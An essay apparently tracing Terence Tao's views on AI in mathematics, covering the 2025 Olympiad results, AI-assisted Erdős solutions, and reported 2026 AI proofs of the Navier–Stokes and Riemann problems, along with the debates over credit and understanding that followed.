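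Tao usually tackles a hard problem by what he calls cheating. If ten things make it difficult, he switches off nine, solves what remains, and then puts the difficulties back. Even with every cheat he knew, he could see no way to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He thought it needed a breakthrough in another area of mathematics, and someone to recognize its relevance. He had "no clue" when that would happen. He was talking about the state of mathematics rather than AI, but the remark soon became outdated. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with the company's model Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

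Tao was more hopeful about the Navier–Stokes problem and had a plan of attack, though he called it a "pipe dream". For a fluid's speed to become infinite, its energy has to move into smaller and smaller regions. If each move takes half as long as the last, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. This doesn't happen in real water because a large eddy breaks up into several smaller ones, the energy spreads out, and viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) slows the flow.

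In a 2016 paper, Tao had forced such a blowup in a modified version of the equations. Pushing the energy onwards as fast as possible failed in three dimensions because the energy ended up spread over several scales. He therefore added delays that worked like airlocks, with each gate opening only after all the energy had arrived from the previous stage. He designed the mechanism like an electronic circuit, using what his wife, who trained as an electrical engineer, had told him about circuits.

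For the real equations, Tao imagined building a computer out of water. Pulses of water would collide and act as logic gates, and the gates would form a machine that builds a smaller copy of itself. The machine would transfer its energy to the copy and switch off, and the copy would do the same, faster. He was inspired by the Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by a few simple rules, in which hobbyists have built logic gates and self-copying machines. But nobody had made the gates out of water, errors would build up, and he did not know how to switch off the larger machine cleanly.

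Other groups were looking for something much simpler. Tao later described the "mainstream" approach as using numerical simulation or machine learning to find a promising candidate for blowup, which then needs a rigorous proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI settled the question in September 2026 with 10,000 AI agents.

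### The 2025 Olympiad

One of Tao's forecasts on the podcast proved wrong within weeks. He knew of a proposal for an AI olympiad, in which AI systems would get the same problems, time limit and judges as the human contestants. He said it would not happen at the 2025 IMO because "the performance is not good enough in the time period".

Tao expected AI to do better in contests where the answer is a number, because a computer can mark those answers during reinforcement learning. A person has to mark a proof written in ordinary language, and developers can't hire enough people to mark billions of attempts.

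On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six IMO problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes him as saying the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* adds that three former IMO medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. The model scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Wei said OpenAI had gone beyond training on "clear-cut, verifiable rewards", the obstacle Tao had described.

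Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Luong and Lockhart write that an advanced version of Gemini worked in ordinary language throughout, within four and a half hours, and that IMO coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'. They call the results "officially graded and certified". A volunteer grader disputed such language in *IMO 2025* (2025), saying that consulting a few individual coordinators is very different from grading through the IMO's official channels. The IMO confirmed that DeepMind's solutions were correct and complete, but it did not validate the system that produced them.

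Tao responded in a series of Mastodon posts, warning against treating AI capability as a single quantity, because the resources and help a system receives can change its results by orders of magnitude. He asked readers to imagine a human team whose leader gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions, lets them use the internet or work together, or gives hints when they get stuck. The leader might also submit only the best of six answers, or quietly withdraw the team if it does badly. Students who might not reliably win bronze under the normal rules could then reliably win gold. Tao said that he would not comment on self-reported results whose methods the company had not disclosed before the competition, and that he was not criticizing any single result.

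AlphaProof benefited from the first two kinds of help in 2024. The 2025 systems had neither, but other items on Tao's list still mattered. DeepMind said its model explored many possible solutions in parallel, which is rather like letting the students work together. The mathematician Emily Riehl made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* about models that generate several solutions and select the best. She also quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said the organization could not confirm how much computing the companies had used or whether humans had been involved.

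These are good reasons not to rank the two systems against each other or against the students, but weaker reasons to doubt that AI had improved a lot. As *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* points out, most teenagers would score zero even with nearly all the help on Tao's list.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes the different objection that the five problems the systems solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Yet Riehl reports that when the testing site MathArena gave the 2025 problems to five models already available, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, none produced a completely correct solution to any of them. Both findings make sense if the new systems improved mainly in reliability. In Tao's example, cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% per step would raise the chance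 of completing a 20-step proof from 12% to 67%, even if the model's ideas were no better.

*DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* reports that both systems failed on the sixth problem, which six of the 630 contestants solved. Wei said that OpenAI's model "knew" it had no correct solution and did not submit one. If so, the model had some of the self-knowledge that Tao had found missing. But recognizing after a few hours that you have no proof is much easier than judging, as Perelman had to, whether an idea is worth years of work.

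## The 2026 interviews: from easy wins to solved famous problems

By early 2026 AI was solving previously unsolved problems as well as Olympiad problems, whose answers the organisers already know. Many of the unsolved problems were posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than 1,000 questions, ranging from famous and very hard to obscure and easy. Tao told *The Atlantic* in February that the first AI solutions were "cheap wins" from a long tail of easy questions.

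The next month, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 Erdős problems, and that about 600 were still open. Almost all of the 50 had practically no literature. Erdős had mentioned these problems once or twice each, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually without writing anything up. The solutions usually combined an obscure technique with some other published result.

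For about a month, AI had solved some of these problems entirely by itself, but then the solutions stopped, though people kept trying. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the list, which had produced only minor observations and a few solutions already in the literature. He said that in systematic tests, an AI tool solved a given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. At that rate, trying 600 open problems would produce 6 to 12 solutions, and only those would appear on social media. Tao wanted standard sets of challenge problems so that AI companies could not publish only their successes.

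Dwarkesh Patel, the host, saw a more optimistic side to this. He argued that a model, unlike a mathematician, can be copied a million times, so once it reaches a certain level, its developer can run it on every problem of that difficulty in every field. Tao agreed that AI is good at breadth and human experts at depth. He expected "a few more" problems to be solved with the next big advance in the models.

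### The helicopter and the survey

In *The Atlantic*, Tao complained that AI proofs are like a helicopter that drops you at your destination, so you miss the journey. Mathematicians work on hard problems partly for the methods they discover along the way, and a finished answer gives them none of that experience. The comparison is a little unfair, since a proof records every step of the argument, even if the steps are hard to follow.

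Working through each problem matters less for the industrial-scale mathematics that Tao had wanted since 2024, which he now described to *The Atlantic* as a move from case studies to population surveys. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), he spoke of doing "statistical studies" on thousands of problems. For example, mathematicians have opinions about which of two methods works better, but they have never tried both on a thousand problems and counted how often each succeeds. Nobody was going to work through that many problems by hand, and failures are as useful as successes for this kind of study.

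Tao also asked developers for AI that gives honest estimates of its confidence and can hold a real conversation with its user. Honest estimates would save a lot of checking, because a mathematician could start with the steps with the lowest confidence.

Tao told Patel that he was "pretty pleased" with his 2023 forecast that AI would become a trustworthy co-author, which he thought had come true almost exactly on schedule. That assessment seems generous given how he described his own work. He said that his current papers would take five times as long without AI, but only because they now contain far more code, pictures and numerical work. He also used AI to search the literature and fix formatting, such as the size of parentheses. He still worked on the hardest part of a problem with pen and paper, and AI would not have saved him much time on a paper like those he wrote in 2020.

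### Cleverness and intelligence

Patel asked about a distinction Tao had drawn between artificial cleverness and artificial intelligence. Tao explained it by describing two mathematicians working on a problem that neither can solve. One has an idea, they test it, and it fails. They modify it and try again, building on each attempt, and gradually work out what fails, what works and where to go next.

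Tao compared AI to a machine that can jump two metres, higher than any human. If you set such machines loose in the dark among cliffs of unknown height, they will reach the top of every low one. But they can't jump part of the way, hold on, pull someone else up and jump again from there. If a jump fails, they start again from the ground. He called this trial and error, or brute force, and said it can work "amazingly well in certain contexts". As he had said in 2024, a model also starts each new session without what it learned in the last.

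This usefully describes how the models of early 2026 worked, but it doesn't limit what they could achieve. A stronger model could solve harder problems in a single attempt. A system that saved its partial results and passed them to the next session would also have some of the persistence Tao found missing, even if the underlying model learned nothing.

### Kepler's six data points

Patel suggested that Johannes Kepler had worked rather like a language model, trying one relationship after another for 20 years. Kepler first believed that the spacing of the six known planets matched the five Platonic solids (the cube and the four other regular solids). This theory was off by about 10% from the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. After years more work, Kepler found that the orbits are ellipses, and later that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance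 from the Sun. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year lasts √(5.2³), or about 11.9, Earth years.

Patel argued that discoveries should follow if AI can keep proposing relationships and a good dataset can test them. Tao replied that AI had already driven the cost of ideas "down to almost zero" and that the bottleneck was now checking them. Journals were reporting very large numbers of AI-generated submissions.

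Checking an idea against data can also mislead for a long time. Kepler fitted his law to only six planets, and Tao thought Kepler was lucky that it was right. Johann Bode later popularized a formula that put the planets at 0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.6, 2.8, 5.2 and 10 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Astronomers knew of no planet at 2.8. Then they found Uranus close to the next distance in the series, 19.6, and the asteroid Ceres at 2.8. The formula had passed two tests on new data, but Bode's law was a fluke. It put the next planet at 38.8, and Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.

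Good ideas can fail early tests too. Copernicus's theory that the planets circle the Sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which astronomers had been correcting for over a thousand years. It became the more accurate theory only when Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, more than half a century later. A system rewarded for accuracy would have learned to reject Copernicus's theory. Tao concluded that developers may never be able to use reinforcement learning to teach AI which ideas are fruitful, because an idea's fruitfulness depends on what other people later do with it.

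The argument is persuasive for new concepts and theories, but much less so for a famous conjecture, because the conjecture is already stated precisely and Lean can check any formal proof of it. Tao nevertheless told Patel that "fully autonomous, one-shot approaches" were the wrong way to attack problems like the Riemann hypothesis. He found it easier to imagine smart humans solving one with extremely powerful AI tools.

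### Navier–Stokes

On 3 September 2026 Tao warned on Mastodon that AI might soon solve the Navier–Stokes problem in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". Until recently he had expected AI both to help solve the problem and to prepare the next round of progress. He added that the answer would have little direct practical use, since engineers and weather forecasters already understand the limits of their simulations well.

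OpenAI's agents were already at work when he posted this. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, which says that OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the million-dollar problems, and then set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours and produced a proof in Lean after another 17. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

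The company published a written proof and the Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the written proof does not match the code. The theorem still holds, because Lean checked a proof of it, but a mathematician who reads the written version to learn why the theorem is true is studying an argument that Lean has not verified.

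There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after hearing about their work, and that he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained its model on their sessions. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

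OpenAI's solution is probably quite different from the computer made of water that Tao had described to Fridman. Willison reports that its approach was similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, which Tao explained on Mastodon. Buckmaster and Alpöge start with a smooth flow and repeatedly add small, rapidly varying ripples. The existing flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until it dominates, just in time for the next one, while the ripples barely affect the larger flow. Like Tao's plan, this method moves to smaller and smaller scales in carefully timed stages, but it has no logic gates and no machine that builds a copy of itself.

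### Hundreds of results, then Riemann

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 350 further results in nearly every subfield of mathematics. Bumiller reports that some mathematicians had been close to solving the same problems after years of work. Torres puts the number of results at 377 and says most came from a single prompt. In March Tao had said that AI was no longer solving even Erdős problems this way.

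Alpöge announced three results on 20 November, two of them with Buckmaster. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao listed them in order of how well people had "digested" them:

- The first is a readable proof, written with Matei Coiculescu as well, that the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without viscosity) can blow up.
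- The second is a new proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes that needs no outside force on the fluid. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it stronger than OpenAI's. Its authors computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller scales and then proved that an exact one lies nearby. Tao said the strategy was clear but the paper still needed proper writing.
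- The third is a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends Riemann's claim to a whole family of similar functions. Alpöge made it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it exists only in Lean.

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four ways in which volunteers had checked it within a day. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Together, these checks very thoroughly address the main weaknesses of a Lean proof, which are a wrong statement and a bug in the kernel.

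They don't explain the proof. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Patel had asked Tao in March about this possibility, a Riemann proof in Lean that nobody could understand, and Tao had not been very worried. He said that anyone can take a single lemma out of a Lean proof and study whether it is routine or new. He added that people could also have AI shorten or summarize the proof, and he again imagined whole professions doing such work.

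AI will have to do most of the sorting of the 17 million lines before people can study anything. Tao wrote on the day of the announcement that digestion would take "some time", but that at least there was a human author to ask. That may help a good deal, because Alpöge should know more about the argument than someone who had typed one prompt. Torres, summarizing Quanta Magazine's coverage, says that Alpöge guided Claude as an expert over months of repeated work.

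### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

Days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and before the October results, Tao told Bumiller, "I'm on a war footing." He was doing very little mathematics. He said there were no rules any more and that he was "numb" to events that would have astonished him a year earlier.

On 11 September he and 24 other Fields Medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test because nobody could solve it without new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying that insight and teaching it to students. They complain that companies rush to announce AI solutions without a proper write-up or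 credit to earlier work.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a major goal of the company's work as helping scientists advance research and technology that benefits everyone. But the company also said it had launched the effort to evaluate a new model, which is the use the medallists object to. Navier–Stokes suits the medallists' argument because, if Tao is right that the answer has little practical use, most of the problem's value lay in what people would have learned by solving it. The medallists would find it harder to make the same complaint about a result that engineers or doctors were waiting for.

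Tao made the historical argument at Harvard on 16 November, four days before the Riemann announcement. FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying that mathematicians had lived for millennia in an era of "proof scarcity". While proofs were scarce, the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of how well mathematics was doing. Now that AI can produce proofs in bulk, that number can rise sharply while people understand no more than before. *The Year Math Changed Forever* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Rivka Galchen's profile of Tao in *The New Yorker* calls this a potential "decoupling" of problem-solving and insight.

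If solved problems are a bad measure, mathematicians need something else to reward. In *If math is more than proof*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", one that makes clear why an argument takes the route it does. This would reward the right thing, but a committee can't use Lean to check whether an explanation is good.

Tao told Green in October that AI companies' interests "are not always aligned" with those of the communities AI is supposed to help. He had joined an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI, formed after OpenAI's announcement. He also said that breaking into a secure server is quite similar to solving a hard mathematical problem, and he saw a serious risk of a major internet or banking outage within about a year.

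Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University is more cheerful. In *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad 2026), he argues that mathematicians choose their own questions and decide which answers they like, so AI cannot use up the subject. He advises them to attempt harder problems and think bigger thoughts. He says AI has so far solved problems by combining known techniques, because reinforcement learning rewards only final success, which "breeds superhuman cleverness" and may miss creativity. This is close to what Tao told Patel. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, disagrees about creativity. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai 2026), he says the systems he has worked with are already producing "beautiful new ideas". The Riemann proof could help settle the disagreement once people understand it, though Tao's first impression was that it draws heavily on existing modern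 number theory.

Tao was hopeful at Harvard too. Mathematics is infinite, he said, and AI still can't write a good textbook. He returned to the idea of surveys, comparing them to giving a drug to a thousand patients after centuries of individual case reports. He advised students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose. He gives AI most of his coding and literature searches and keeps the mathematics for himself. This division of work is easier for a professor who has had tenure since he was 24 than for a student who needs results to get a job. Tao had told Bumiller that people starting out have more to fear from AI than he does.
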